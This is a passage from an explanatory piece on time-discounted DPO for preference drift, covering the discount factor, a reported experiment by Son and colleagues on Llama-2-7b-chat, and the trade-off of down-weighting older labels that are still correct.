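Here t is when the person made the choice, T is the present, and σ is the logistic function. The value of h rises as the model favors the preferred response more strongly than it did before training. If γ is 1, every choice counts equally, as in ordinary DPO. With γ = 0.95, a choice made 14 time steps before the newest has about half its weight, and one made 50 steps before has about 8%.

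Son and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat with simulated drift. In one experiment, one automatic scorer chose the preferred responses up to a set date and another chose them afterwards. When the change came late and affected most of the choices, the new method was up to 20% more accurate than standard methods at predicting current preferences. When preferences didn't change, it did about as well as ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt instead of changing the weights made no meaningful difference.

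In that experiment, the new method and ordinary DPO also performed about equally when the two scorers disagreed on at most 70% of choices. The experts who labeled web pages twice changed only 18% of their labels, so discounting labels by date might not help much with drift of that size. A stricter threshold also matters less for choices between two responses, although a new criterion can reverse them.

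Discounting by date also reduces the weight of old labels that are still correct. In the stricter-standard example, all 30 early fails and 55 of the 70 early passes still hold. A team that knows the grader only added a requirement can keep the fails at full weight and have her recheck the passes.
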